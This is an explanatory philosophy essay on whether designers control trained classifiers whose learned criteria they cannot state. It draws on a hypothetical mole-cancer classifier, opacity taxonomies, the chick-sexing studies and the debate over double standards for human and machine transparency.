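# Whether designers control classifiers whose learned criteria they cannot state

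## How a classifier learns a criterion nobody wrote

A classifier is a system that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts incoming messages into "spam" and "not spam", and a program in a skin clinic might sort photographs of moles into "cancerous" and "benign". Programmers used to write the sorting rules themselves. Many classifiers are now built by machine learning, in which people collect examples they have already sorted and a computer adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs agree with their sorting. The resulting classifier can work very well even when its designers cannot say which property of its inputs it responds to. Some philosophers infer that the designers do not control such a classifier. Other philosophers and computer scientists reply that controlling a machine has never required the ability to state such a property.

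### Rules that people write

The philosopher Scott Robbins, in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (2025), gives an example of the older method. A bank approves a loan for anyone who earns more than 5,000 euros a month, or who earns more than 3,000 and has no debt, and refuses everyone else. He calls the rule problematic, and a real one would need many more clauses. But an applicant who earns 3,500 euros and has an unpaid car loan can learn exactly why the bank refused, and a manager who thinks the debt clause is too harsh can find and change it. Matthias makes a similar observation in *The responsibility gap* (2004) about expert systems, which are programs that store a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. People can inspect and correct those rules at any time.

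Writing explicit rules fails when nobody knows what the rules are. Hebron (2016) points out in *Machine Learning for Designers* that most people can explain how to scramble an egg but not how they recognise a face. Handwritten digits posed the same problem because people write a 7 in too many ways for anyone to list. According to Robbins, this is why reading digits became the first interesting use of machine learning.

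### Weights, loss and threshold

Designers usually train a classifier by supervised learning. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes this as a search through a family of functions for one that fits labelled examples. These examples are the training data, and each label is the class that the designers want the input to receive.

Take a mole classifier with only two inputs. (The numbers are illustrative and come from no real clinic.) Someone measures the width of each mole in centimetres and gives its colour variation a mark from 0, for a uniform brown, to 1, for many shades. Every mole in the collection has also had a biopsy, the laboratory examination of a tissue sample, and the biopsy result supplies the label: 1 for cancerous, 0 for benign. The function multiplies each input by an adjustable number, called a weight, and adds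 the products:

score = (w₁ × width) + (w₂ × colour variation)

Before training the weights are arbitrary, say 0.2 each. The first mole is 0.8 cm wide with a colour variation of 0.9, so it scores 0.34. Its label is 1. A loss function turns the gap into a quantity that the training program can reduce; the squared loss, a common choice, gives (1 − 0.34)², or about 0.44. Calculus then yields the slope of the loss for each weight, that is, how fast the loss would change if that weight alone moved a little. The program shifts every weight a short way downhill:

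new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope)

With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become roughly 0.31 and 0.32. The same mole now scores 0.53, and its loss has halved to 0.22. Suppose the next mole is benign, 0.6 cm wide, with a colour variation of 0.1. It scores 0.22 but its label is 0, so the width weight falls by 0.026 and the colour weight by only 0.004. The width weight falls more because each correction is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies, and this mole was wide and evenly coloured.

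After thousands of small corrections, the weights might settle at 0.3 for width and 0.8 for colour variation. The function only outputs a score, so someone must set a threshold to sort the moles. A mole 0.9 cm wide with a colour variation of 0.2 scores 0.43, which counts as benign if the threshold is 0.5 but cancerous if it is 0.4. The designers then try the function on a test set, a batch of labelled moles that they kept out of training. They accept the function if it does well; otherwise, they change some settings and train again.

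Nobody wrote the numbers 0.3 and 0.8, but anyone can work out the rule they produce. An extra 0.1 of colour variation counts for as much as an extra 2.7 millimetres of width. A dermatologist could apply the rule herself with a ruler and a colour chart, and she might well object that a perfectly uniform mole would have to be almost 1.7 cm across before the classifier flagged it.

So people may be able to state a rule that came from training. Hebron gives an even smaller example, a device that should accept a figure only if it is both shaded and closed. An engineer who knows the rule gives each property a weight of 0.5 and sets the threshold at 1. The Perceptron, a learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt invented in 1957, could reach suitable weights from examples by repeated correction. A person reading the finished device could not tell whether an engineer chose the weights or the machine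 learned them, and would not need to know this to state the rule.

### From two measurements to raw pixels

A deep neural network can be trained on photographs of the same moles, without anyone measuring them first. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum (one common choice replaces every negative sum with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces the score. The network may have millions of weights, and training proceeds as before, using labels, loss, slopes and corrections.

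In the two-input rule, each weight multiplied a quantity that a person had chosen and named beforehand. In the network, a first-layer weight may multiply the redness of a point forty rows down, which is on the mole in one photograph and on healthy skin in the next. Weights in later layers multiply combinations of such values, and these combinations don't line up neatly with things that have names. The philosopher Emanuele Ratti, in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes the representations in such networks as distributed, meaning that many neurons help represent one feature and each neuron helps represent many. A dermatologist who reads the weights one by one will therefore find nothing like "colour counts for more than width".

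The designers cannot put the criterion in terms that they could apply to a new mole or judge to be sensible or foolish, which makes it unstatable in the sense that matters here. They can print all the weights and, with enough patience, recompute any score by hand, but this gives them the whole criterion only in a thin sense.

Watching the training does not supply a written version of the criterion either. Stein and Raidl stress that researchers have full access to the algorithm, data, settings and code, and still do not understand much of what happens. One reason is that the correction to each weight depends on the current values of all the others and affects later corrections. In the two-input case, one could say that a wide, benign mole had lowered the weight for width. When millions of weights change together, such an account of any one of them explains very little.

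The learned criterion, which is the property of the inputs that the trained classifier in fact responds to, may also differ from the property that the label names. This difficulty matters more for patients. Suppose that most photographs of cancerous moles came from a hospital with yellowish lamps. A network that responded to the yellowish light would reduce the loss about as much as one that responded to the moles, because the loss measures only agreement with the labels. If the test photographs came from the same hospital, the test would not expose the error. Researchers call such a criterion a shortcut, and Ratti gives the example of a network that separates cancer from non-cancer using non-medical information in the image. The two-input rule could hardly have gone wrong in this way, because its designers gave it only two measurements of the mole.

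Suppose a bank replaces its hand-written loan rule with a network trained on its old applications, with income, debts, occupation, address and payment history as inputs. Robbins observes that leaving race out of the inputs does not keep it out of the criterion, because an address, a name or some combination that nobody thought of may serve as a proxy for it. Robbins also counts loan refusals among the outputs that no one can independently verify. A biopsy settles whether a classifier was right about a mole, but an applicant whom the bank has refused never gets the chance to repay.

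### What the designers choose

Training finds the weights, but the designers make several choices before it starts. They decide which moles go into the collection, and so whether it contains enough dark skin. They also decide what the labels record. For the loan classifier, the label could be whether a borrower repaid or what a loan officer decided at the time. These labels would produce different classifiers, and the one trained on officers' decisions would reproduce their habits along with their good sense. The designers also choose the loss function and the architecture, meaning the number of layers and neurons and how they connect.

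The threshold is the most direct control designers have over a finished classifier. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 moles, 50 are cancerous. At a threshold of 0.5, the network flags 40 of the cancers and 60 benign moles. At 0.3, it flags 48 of the cancers and 190 benign moles. The lower threshold gives eight more patients a timely diagnosis and 130 more healthy people a needless biopsy. Mathematics can't determine which threshold is better. Matthias describes a program for finding lung cancer cells whose designers faced this choice. They made missed cancers very improbable and accepted more false alarms. But moving the threshold doesn't change how the network ranks the moles. Designers choose the score at which a mole is flagged, after training has already fixed what produces a high score. If the network responds to the lamps, a lower threshold flags more moles under yellowish light.

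Other choices do affect the weights, though often in ways that the designers cannot foresee. Stein and Raidl report experiments on the random numbers from which training starts. With one type of neuron, a different way of drawing those numbers changed the test-set error by as much as 12 per cent; in other cases, such a change determined whether training succeeded. Stein and Raidl add that researchers have few principled guidelines for this choice and often guess. Designers therefore influence the learned criterion, but they do not pick it directly.

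### The argument in premises

The case against the designers' control can be put in four lines:

1. The classifier sorts its inputs by a learned criterion.
2. Its designers cannot state that criterion.
3. Whoever cannot state the criterion by which a system sorts does not control the sorting.
4. So the designers do not control the sorting.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and their words keep the same meaning throughout. The first premise is hard to deny, since "learned criterion" means whatever the classifier responds to. The second is a factual claim about a particular classifier at a particular time. It is false of the two-input mole rule and, as far as anyone can tell from the weights alone, true of the network. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is a claim about what control is and must use "state" in the same sense as the second. If reciting the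 weights counts as stating the criterion, the designers can state it and the second premise is false. If stating it requires usable terms, the second premise is much more plausible, but someone then has to explain why control should require usable terms.

Matthias argues that people can train a network to draw distinctions for which they have no algorithm, and that manufacturers lose control of machines that learn, and with it responsibility for them. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science whose work Ratti reconstructs, supports the second claim by pointing out that people build the hardware and the architecture, while the computer constructs the details of the internal representations.

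Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, disputes both the second and third premises. He argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because its makers know what they built it to do and can study its inputs, outputs and effects, and that people often don't need to know the precise mechanism. This only partly answers the second premise. Knowing what a mole classifier is for means knowing the label, but the problem arose because the learned criterion differed from the label. Kroll gives the example of a credit model that rates borrowers by the quality of their clothes, which he says a careful evaluation should reject. That seems right, but the evaluator first has to discover that the model is using clothes. His stronger reply is that experiments and new data can reveal such criteria, though how often they do is an empirical question.

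Ratti disputes the third premise and largely does not contest the second. He thinks opacity reduces control only for certain goals, chiefly explanation. In his view, a scientist who wants to sort tumours into stable groups can check the groups against clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing how the network formed them.

Robbins accepts the second premise for machine learning in general but applies the third selectively. He thinks the biopsy gives the doctor using the mole classifier all the control that an explanation could offer. But in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues that refusing a loan calls for an explanation. He concludes that a bank should not use machine learning for such decisions and should instead write the considerations, the factors that count for or against an applicant, into the program by hand.

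## What it means that a criterion cannot be stated

The argument's second premise is that the designers cannot state the learned criterion. That can be true for different reasons, some of which have little to do with control. Suppose someone asks the designers of the network that sorts mole photographs what it responds to, and gets no answer.

### Five reasons for having no answer

Designers may be unable to state a criterion only because nobody has tried to find it. The network may respond to something as ordinary as a ragged outline, and a week of experiments with altered photographs would show this, but the team had a deadline and the test results were good. In that case, "cannot state" only means "cannot state yet". If the rest of the argument is sound, the designers would gain control of the network by running the experiments, without changing any weights. That isn't absurd, since a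 driver also gains some control over an unfamiliar car by finding out which switch works the headlights. But it means the argument's conclusion holds only until the designers identify the criterion.

The designers may also know the criterion but keep it as a trade secret when their company sells the classifier to clinics. The dermatologist who uses it and her patient then cannot state the criterion, but the designers can, so the second premise is false. Secrecy takes control away from people outside the company without reducing the designers' control.

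The designers can instead answer completely, but only by handing over all the weights with instructions for combining them. Ten million weights, printed at 500 to a page, would fill 20,000 pages. A dermatologist working by hand would need more than three years of nonstop work to classify one mole, assuming she took ten seconds per multiplication and used each weight only once.

A fourth possibility is that the network responds to something fairly simple for which people have no concept. It might flag moles whose pigment has a texture that no dermatologist has learned to see. The designers could pick out photographs with a lot of this texture and others with little, but they would have no word for it and would not know whether it was related to cancer. Ratti gives an example from psychiatry, in which a psychiatrist who helps prepare brain images for a network can choose features such as cortical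 thickness, which the discipline already measures and debates. When the network constructs its own features from the raw images, it is hard to tell how it built them or whether they reflect anything psychiatrists consider relevant.

*Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) describes a harder version of this problem in models that group data without labels. It uses the term "semantic opacity" for cases where scientists could translate the groups into scientific concepts only if they already had a theory of the domain they hoped to learn about. The mole network's outputs avoid this difficulty because the designers named the two classes in advance, but the features inside the network have no such names.

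Finally, there may be no single criterion to state. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein looked for something common to all games and found nothing. Chess has a winner, but a child throwing a ball against a wall does not win or lose, and patience needs only one player. Games resemble one another in overlapping ways, and people use the word "game" well without a definition. The moles that the network flags may likewise have overlapping similarities but no visible property that they all share. Some have ragged outlines, some have several colours, and some are lopsided.

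The comparison with games is imperfect, because people hesitate over borderline games, while the network gives every photograph a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. The flagged moles therefore all share one property, which keeps the first premise true, but only in an uninformative way. If the resemblances are few, the designers can list them, and a dermatologist can use a list like "ragged or multicoloured or lopsided". But if there are thousands, the list is not much better than the 20,000 pages.

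### Whether the weights are already a statement

One objection is that the second premise is false, because the weights are a full statement of the criterion. *Neural networks are rather transparent* (2017), a blog post by Bayesian Investor, argues roughly this. It responds to a comment imagining a future prisoner who asks why he was denied parole and learns that nobody can find out "even in principle". Bayesian Investor replies that people can write out a network's choice as a sum of its inputs, each multiplied by a number, even if the sum goes on for another thousand terms. On this view the difficulty is mostly complexity, much as with the tax code, which legislators have stated despite its complexity.

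This is a good reply to "even in principle", since nothing in the network is hidden from its designers. But a weighted sum that accounts for one choice may not state the criterion behind all of them. Take a tiny network that looks at two neighbouring points in a photograph, with brightness *a* and *b* on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. One neuron computes *a* − *b* and another computes *b* − *a*. Each replaces a negative result with zero, and the last neuron adds the two:

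score = max(0, *a* − *b*) + max(0, *b* − *a*)

In a photograph where *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.2, only the first neuron produces anything, and the score is *a* − *b*, or 0.7. If the values are swapped, the score is still 0.7, but it now equals *b* − *a*. Both calculations are correct, but someone who saw only the first would conclude that brightness at the first point raises the score, and someone who saw only the second would conclude that it lowers it. The network responds to contrast, whichever point is lighter. A network for moles might well contain a piece like this, because contrast between neighbouring points marks the border of a mole.

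A full-sized network built from neurons of this kind behaves in the same way. Its score for any one photograph is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, but the weights and constant usually differ between photographs, so the sum that explains one score generally won't explain another.

A defender of the objection can still appeal to the weights, which fix the score for every photograph. In the tiny network, a reader can get from the formula to the word "contrast" because there are only two neurons. With millions of weights, the difficulty is getting from the numbers to a usable word. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that a powerful enough computer could follow every molecule in a glass of water, but asks how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in the resulting mountain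 of tape. Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that someone with a neural network's weights could trace a new image through thousands of neurons and predict its class, but still not know why the network classified it successfully or how much each neuron contributed.

Bayesian Investor anticipates some of this and suspects that people want too much. The post lists things they may be asking for when they find a network's explanation unsatisfying:

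- a translation into ordinary or philosophical language that loses no information
- no arbitrary-looking numbers
- something short enough to hold in working memory
- a version with only what matters in the present context, leaving out the complexity that handles obscure cases
- an account that fully reflects the human intentions behind the concept.

According to the post, some of these are at least as hard as building an AI with human-level abilities. That may be true of the first, which nobody has managed even for the concept of a chair. But a designer needs much less to control the mole network. The summary "it mostly responds to yellow light" leaves out a great deal, but it is enough for her to see that she should photograph some moles under other lamps. She would not learn that from the 20,000 pages, even though they leave nothing out.

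Bayesian Investor also expects that it would be fairly easy to show the prisoner that every factor in the decision looked somewhat sensible. This is plausible if the inputs are things like age and previous convictions, but not if the input is a photograph. The factors are then the redness or brightness of single points, and no one can judge whether the redness of one point is a sensible reason to suspect cancer.

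The weights are therefore a complete statement that nobody can use, and the second premise survives the objection as a claim about usable statements.

### What the philosophers' terms cover

Philosophers mostly discuss these matters as opacity, a lack of access to what a system has learned or to why it gives an output. Their definitions differ on who lacks access and to what, and only some of these definitions describe what the second premise claims.

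Jenna Burrell, who studies how algorithms affect society, distinguished three forms of opacity, which Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box* (2016) labels intentional, illiterate and intrinsic. Opacity is intentional when people deliberately conceal how a system works from those it affects. It is illiterate when only people with technical training can understand the system. It is intrinsic when it comes from a basic mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and, in Burrell's words as Creel quotes them, "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation". Designers have the training and are not hiding the network from themselves, so the premise that they cannot state its criteria has to be about intrinsic opacity. Creel also sets aside concealment and lack of expertise to concentrate on what troubles skilled makers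 and users.

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, also divides opacity partly by who lacks knowledge. Under shallow opacity, a bank's customer does not know why it refused her a card, although the bank could find out. Under standard opacity, the experts do not know either. Under deep opacity, they could not know. Deep opacity concerns what information anyone might ever extract from a set of data, which is a different question from the one the premise raises. The answer depends on methods that nobody has invented yet and on other data that someone may later add. Not knowing what a finished mole network responds to is a case of standard opacity.

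Philosophers most often quote the definition of epistemic opacity that Humphreys gave when writing about computer simulations. He calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all the epistemically relevant elements of the process. It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of them. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, calls the first kind weak epistemic opacity and argues that opacity comes in degrees. Only the weak definition mentions a time. A person may later learn what she does not know now, but a limit set by her nature would remain.

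Neither definition quite matches the second premise. Under the first, a process is opaque to anyone who does not know all of its relevant elements, which is a demanding standard. Nobody remembers the thousands of small corrections that produced the weights of 0.3 and 0.8 in the two-input mole rule. If those corrections count as relevant elements, the training was opaque to the designers, even though they can state the resulting rule in a sentence. Durán and Formanek, whose version Müller finds more useful, refer to the steps of a justification instead of the elements of the process. They call a process opaque to X at t if X lacks access to those steps and cannot survey them all. Their definition fits a refused loan better than the mole rule, since the applicant wants to know whether the bank had good grounds.

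Humphreys later adapted his idea to neural networks. Ratti reports that this "representational opacity" covers both how a network constructs its model and what the model contains. The representations are distributed over many neurons. They are also implicit, meaning that people need some inference or transformation to work out what they refer to, and often no one knows which one is needed. The second premise concerns only what the model contains.

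Boge distinguishes how-opacity (h-opacity), which concerns how a network changes its function in response to data, from what-opacity (w-opacity), which concerns what the network has learned from the data and now uses to tell cases apart. Gim, in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, applies this distinction to existing explanation methods and argues that many of them leave the learned structure largely unexplained, even when they make the computation easier to see.

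A similar pair of terms is training-opacity and inference-opacity. A network is training-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say how, in general, its training data led to its weights. It is inference-opaque if they cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. The two-input mole rule is training-opaque once people have forgotten the order of the corrections, but it is not inference-opaque. A spam filter could be inference-opaque without being training-opaque. Suppose it stores a million words and, for each one, the share of past messages containing it that were spam. Anyone can say where each number came from, but no one can grasp how a million of them combine to classify messages.

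Creel's three kinds of transparency apply to programs in general. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, and structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out. Run transparency is knowing how the program actually ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Creel argues that someone can have any one of these without the others. She illustrates run transparency with a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can corrupt the data by flipping single bits. Nobody would find that error by reading the code. The designers of the mole network could understand every line of its code and know that no stray particle had disturbed it, and still not know what criterion it uses.

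The designers lack functional transparency, but Creel points out in a footnote that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns, and that the term applies to both. The designers chose the learning algorithm and can usually write it out. The second premise is about the learned algorithm. In the other vocabularies, the premise is that the network is inference-opaque and what-opaque to its designers. It needs to include essential opacity only if the conclusion is that the designers will never have control.

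### Knowing the label without knowing the criterion

Designers can usually say what they want a classifier to identify, which for the mole network is moles that a biopsy would show to be cancerous. This describes the label, but it is easy to mistake for a description of the criterion the network learned, because the two can agree on almost every photograph.

In the yellow-lamp example, a collection might contain 500 photographs of cancerous moles, all but six taken under yellow lamps, and 500 of benign moles, all but six taken under white light. A network that sorted only by the lamps would agree with the biopsies 988 times out of 1,000. Its designers could truthfully report that it separates cancerous from benign moles with 98.8 per cent accuracy. They could learn that it ignored the moles only from the 12 photographs in which the lamp and the biopsy disagree, and an overall score doesn't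 show those results separately.

The claim that the network detects cancer is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that the outputs mostly match the biopsies, which the designers know, or that the network responds to signs of the disease, which they may only be assuming. A photograph records light, not cells, so the network must respond to some visible property that goes along with cancer. Even perfect accuracy would not show which property that is. This matters when the clinic buys a new camera, because the property may not go along with cancer in the new photographs.

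The criterion behind the labels can be hard to state as well. If the labels come from dermatologists' opinions instead of from biopsies, the designers can say that they want "moles that a dermatologist would find suspicious". But the dermatologists may not be able to say what makes a mole suspicious to them. Their skill would then be an example of what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. The designers would have two unstated criteria, the dermatologists' and the network's, and matching outputs would not show that the criteria were the same.

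### Which of these inabilities last

Whether people can state a criterion depends on who they are and what methods they have, as well as on the system. Humphreys's weak definition allows for this because it defines opacity relative to an agent and a time. By contrast, the "received view" that Facchini and Termine describe in the technical literature treats opacity as an intrinsic property of machine-learning systems, which results from their complexity and their not working with symbols. If opacity depended only on the system in this way, a network would stay opaque for as long as it existed.

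Secrecy ends when the company publishes the criterion, by choice or because someone forces it to, and this requires no new tool. If the criterion cannot be stated because nobody has looked for it, the inability ends when somebody looks, provided that the tools exist.

When designers can offer only the weights, a shorter statement of the criterion may still exist, and a better tool may find it. If none exists, their inability to state the criterion more briefly is permanent for that network. Mathematicians have proved that there is no general procedure for finding the shortest description of a given object, so a failed search does little to show that no shorter statement exists. Designers may not need an exact description, however. A rough summary of ten million weights, such as "mostly the lamps", would still be useful.

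Missing concepts are probably less permanent than they sound. Dermatologists could learn to see the unfamiliar texture from examples and then name it, as people have done with many other patterns. Semantic opacity, though, remains until someone develops a theory, and *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* argues that techniques for making models more interpretable are not well suited to removing it. Some properties may also involve more things than a person can keep in mind at once, and for these "impossible, given the nature of X" would be the right description.

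It is hard to be sure that any actual criterion is impossible to state. Humphreys calls simulations essentially opaque, but grants that if mathematicians found exact solutions to the equations, the opacity between a model and its application would disappear. So at least some of the impossibility seems to depend on the current state of mathematics. Creel thinks it is premature to stop insisting on transparency, and notes that partial transparency is often available when full transparency is not.

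If the flagged moles really have nothing in common beyond their scores, better tools won't find a shared feature. Its absence is a property of the function that training produced, and will last as long as the weights stay the same. The designers can still describe the resemblances one group of moles at a time. They can also train another network on different photographs, and that network may sort by a criterion they can state.

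## Human experts who cannot say how they sort

People also sort things by criteria they cannot state. A dermatologist may be sure that a mole looks suspicious without being able to say why, and nobody infers that her clinic has lost control of its diagnoses. If the clinic can control her work, perhaps designers can control a network without being able to state what it responds to. This is the parity argument, an objection to the third premise of the case against the designers, which is that whoever cannot state a system's sorting criterion does not control the sorting.

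### Knowing more than one can tell

Polanyi wrote of such skills in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Recognising a face is the standard example. He thought that all knowledge, including knowledge of written rules, rests on tacit knowledge. Even the two-input mole rule depends on tacit knowledge, because a dermatologist has to see where the mole ends before she can measure its width.

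The economist David Autor applied the idea to automation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). Computers took over much of bookkeeping and repetitive factory work because programmers could write down the steps. Programmers could not do the same for persuading a customer, because people who are good at it cannot say how they do it. Machine learning offers a way around this obstacle. If a clinic replaces its dermatologist with a network trained on her opinions, it relies on an unstated criterion, just as it did before.

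The dermatologist knows that she has no answer, but the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often give a wrong one. In one of their experiments, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their own judgments often have no access to the causes and rely instead on common ideas about what would cause such a judgment.

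The shoppers in the experiment had no good reason for any choice, because the stockings were identical. People may explain their choices better when the options differ. Still, an employer cannot assume that an expert who confidently states her criterion is right about it.

### The chick sexers

Philosophers' favourite example of an expert who cannot say how they sort is the chick sexer. Egg producers want hens, but a cockerel's comb appears only about a month after hatching, and until then producers are feeding birds they cannot use. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) recounts how people in Japan found a visible difference between newly hatched males and females in the late 1920s. A Japanese delegation demonstrated the method in Canada in 1934, and schools for chick sexers opened in Washington state and California the same year.

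A chick sexer holds the chick in one hand, opens its vent with gentle pressure and looks for a bump the size of a pinhead, called the bead. Professionals look at each chick for about half a second, sort around 1,000 an hour and get more than 98 per cent right. Yet Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that they often claim to have no idea how they decide. He quotes one who said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

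The psychologist Irving Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to find the difference between male and female chicks in a published set of 18 pictures. Then he read a newspaper article about Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. Biederman and Shiffrar watched Carlson work and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they could see that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. They sketched the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that this was the difference between the sexes.

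They then put the difference on an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. Thirty-six students and academics with no experience of chick sexing sorted the 18 pictures, nine of each sex. About half then read the sheet, and everyone sorted the pictures again in a new order. Those who read the sheet improved from 60.5 to 84 per cent correct, while those who didn't fell from 59.0 to 54.1 per cent. Five professionals with an average of 24 years' full-time experience scored 72 per cent.

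The novices could not have replaced the professionals at a hatchery. Nobody had taught them to handle a live chick, and the pictures came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types. A professional can also press on a live chick's bead to make its shape clearer. Biederman and Shiffrar estimated that on pictures of a normal mix of types, the professionals would have scored 84 per cent and the instructed novices 90. The people with and without the sheet came from different universities, which weakens the comparison, though their initial scores were almost equal.

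The pattern of errors is better evidence of the criterion than the scores are, because people can reach the same score in different ways. Before instruction, the novices' accuracy on each picture correlated only weakly with the professionals' (0.21, where 1 would be a perfect match). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82. All five professionals also misjudged one female whose hollow bead looks rounded in the photograph, a mistake to expect from people who judge by the bead's shape.

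So a criterion that had seemed impossible to state fit on a sheet of paper. The sexers could already put some of it into words. Some called males "round" and females "pointy", and they said that they looked at the bead. But none remembered seeing a simple diagram in training, where they sexed live birds and experts checked the results. Their inability seems to have been mostly of the mildest kind, in which nobody has seriously tried to find the criterion. Three decades later, Pacific Standard's *The Lucrative Art of Chicken Sexing* (2018) still called their accuracy a riddle.

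The sheet did not cover everything. The sexers said they took about 2.4 months to reach 95 per cent accuracy and between two and six years to reach their best. They spent the extra years learning rare types, and they estimated that there were anywhere from 45 for each sex to more than 1,000. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that experts recognise these types by matching them to remembered cases. One sentence can state most of the criterion, but the rest may be a very long list of such cases.

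Horsey suspects that other skills of this sort also depend on separate cues, even when experts feel that they take in the whole at a glance. His best evidence comes from reading experiments in which people asked whether a word named a flower often wrongly accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose". This suggests that they were turning letters into sounds without noticing. The finding is a reason to look for cues in other expert judgments, though those cues may not all fit on a sheet.

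### How hatcheries managed without the sheet

Hatcheries had employed sexers for half a century before Biederman and Shiffrar wrote their instructions, and kept careful records of each sexer's accuracy. When sexers disagreed about a bird, they settled the matter by cutting it open and looking at its sex organs. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid its sexers a cent for every correct bird and charged them 35 cents for every mistake. A sexer who sorted 1,000 chicks an hour would have earned $2.80 an hour at 98 per cent accuracy and $6.40 at 99 per cent. Anyone below about 97 per cent would have owed the hatchery money. A manager could enforce these terms without knowing which features distinguished male chicks from female ones.

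This manager seems to have controlled the sorting, since she chose the sorters, checked how well they sorted and penalized them when they did it badly. If that is control, the third premise is false as a general rule.

However, checking results gave her control only over the results that someone checked. Sexers could hide a possible mistake by calling a doubtful chick male, presumably because nobody would keep the discarded males long enough to find a hen among them. A bank has the same problem with applicants it refuses, because it never learns whether they would have repaid.

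A critic could also accept the parity and conclude that employers lack control too. If a loan officer turns people down because of their clothes but sincerely cites their debts, perhaps the bank never controlled its lending. This is much easier to believe of the bank than of the hatchery, where anyone could settle a dispute about a chick's sex by cutting it open. The parity argument is therefore strongest where the employer can independently tell a right answer from a wrong one.

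### The dispute over a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, make the best-known case for holding people and machines to the same standard of transparency. They grant that people give reasons for their decisions, but deny that these reasons reveal the process that produced the decisions. A judge can list the factors she weighed in sentencing someone, but how her brain arrived at the weights remains hidden. They conclude that higher-stakes decisions should require more transparency, whether a person or a machine makes them. They would probably accept a stricter standard for machines if machines became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

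Research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, which Young (2022) summarises for the British Psychological Society, suggests that people may already hold machines to a stricter standard than humans because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. If so, part of the demand for transparent machines comes from this mistaken belief.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) defend the double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*. They discuss the Lion Air crash of October 2018, which killed all 189 people on board a Boeing 737 Max. A faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and the plane's software repeatedly pushed it down. To fix the problem, an engineer needs to know that the design relied on a single sensor. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing would not help her do that. The example shows that design details can matter more than reasons.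 But engineers had written the software's rules by hand, so they could state its criterion, and people still lost control of the plane.

Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can redesign an algorithm but cannot rewire a brain, which they think gives people more control over algorithms and so more responsibility for what algorithms do. Their argument for stricter transparency therefore depends on designers having control, which is the point in dispute. The argument fits hand-written software better than a trained network, whose designers do not pick the criterion directly.

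Their other argument concerns what they call proper black boxes, such as an imagined dog-recognition network in which a decisive feature combines four pixel values, one of them raised to the seventh power. Nobody can translate this into a reason such as "it has four legs". Zerilli and colleagues want machines to offer explanations like those people give one another, for instance that a driver would have qualified for cheaper insurance with fewer trips at night. Such an explanation is possible when the feature is the number of trips, but not when it is a complicated combination of pixel values. In that case Günther and Kasirzadeh would turn to the details of the design, which for a trained network mostly means examining the weights.

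Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks both sides compare machines with the wrong people, namely ordinary reasoners, who can usually explain themselves to others. Patients rely on doctors whose reasoning they could follow only after years of training, and Ross suggests that people might reasonably rely on some opaque AI in a similar way. But a second doctor can follow the first one's reasoning and object to it, and nobody can do that with the mole network.

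### Differences that the comparison hides

A hatchery manager hiring a new chick sexer already knows roughly what he can see, what will tire him and what sort of mistakes he will make. Hill's objection in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* rests on this familiarity. He is willing to grant that machines are as transparent as people, but he worries that human opacity is stable and similar from person to person, while machines learn from very different data and may reach decisions in ways that no human would. In his more modest example, people are racist in predictable ways, but a machine may be racist in new ways that are harder to detect.

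When a tray had produced an unusual number of males, sexers were tempted to call the remaining doubtful chicks female, although the sex of one chick doesn't depend on the others in the tray. Every sexer Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed knew about this shortcut and resisted it. It is a common human error, known as the gambler's fallacy. The mole network's response to yellow lamps is an equally simple error, but one that no dermatologist would make, so a clinic might never think to check for it.

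Some failures of networks are stranger still. In 2014 the computer scientists Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy changed the pixels of a panda photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a network classified the result as a gibbon. Nobody could have predicted that by looking at the photograph. People also fail on unusual inputs, but their mistakes can be easy to understand. Horsey tells of bird-watchers who gathered to see a wading bird and didn't recognise its general look until it came closer and they saw that it was a common species with its tail missing.

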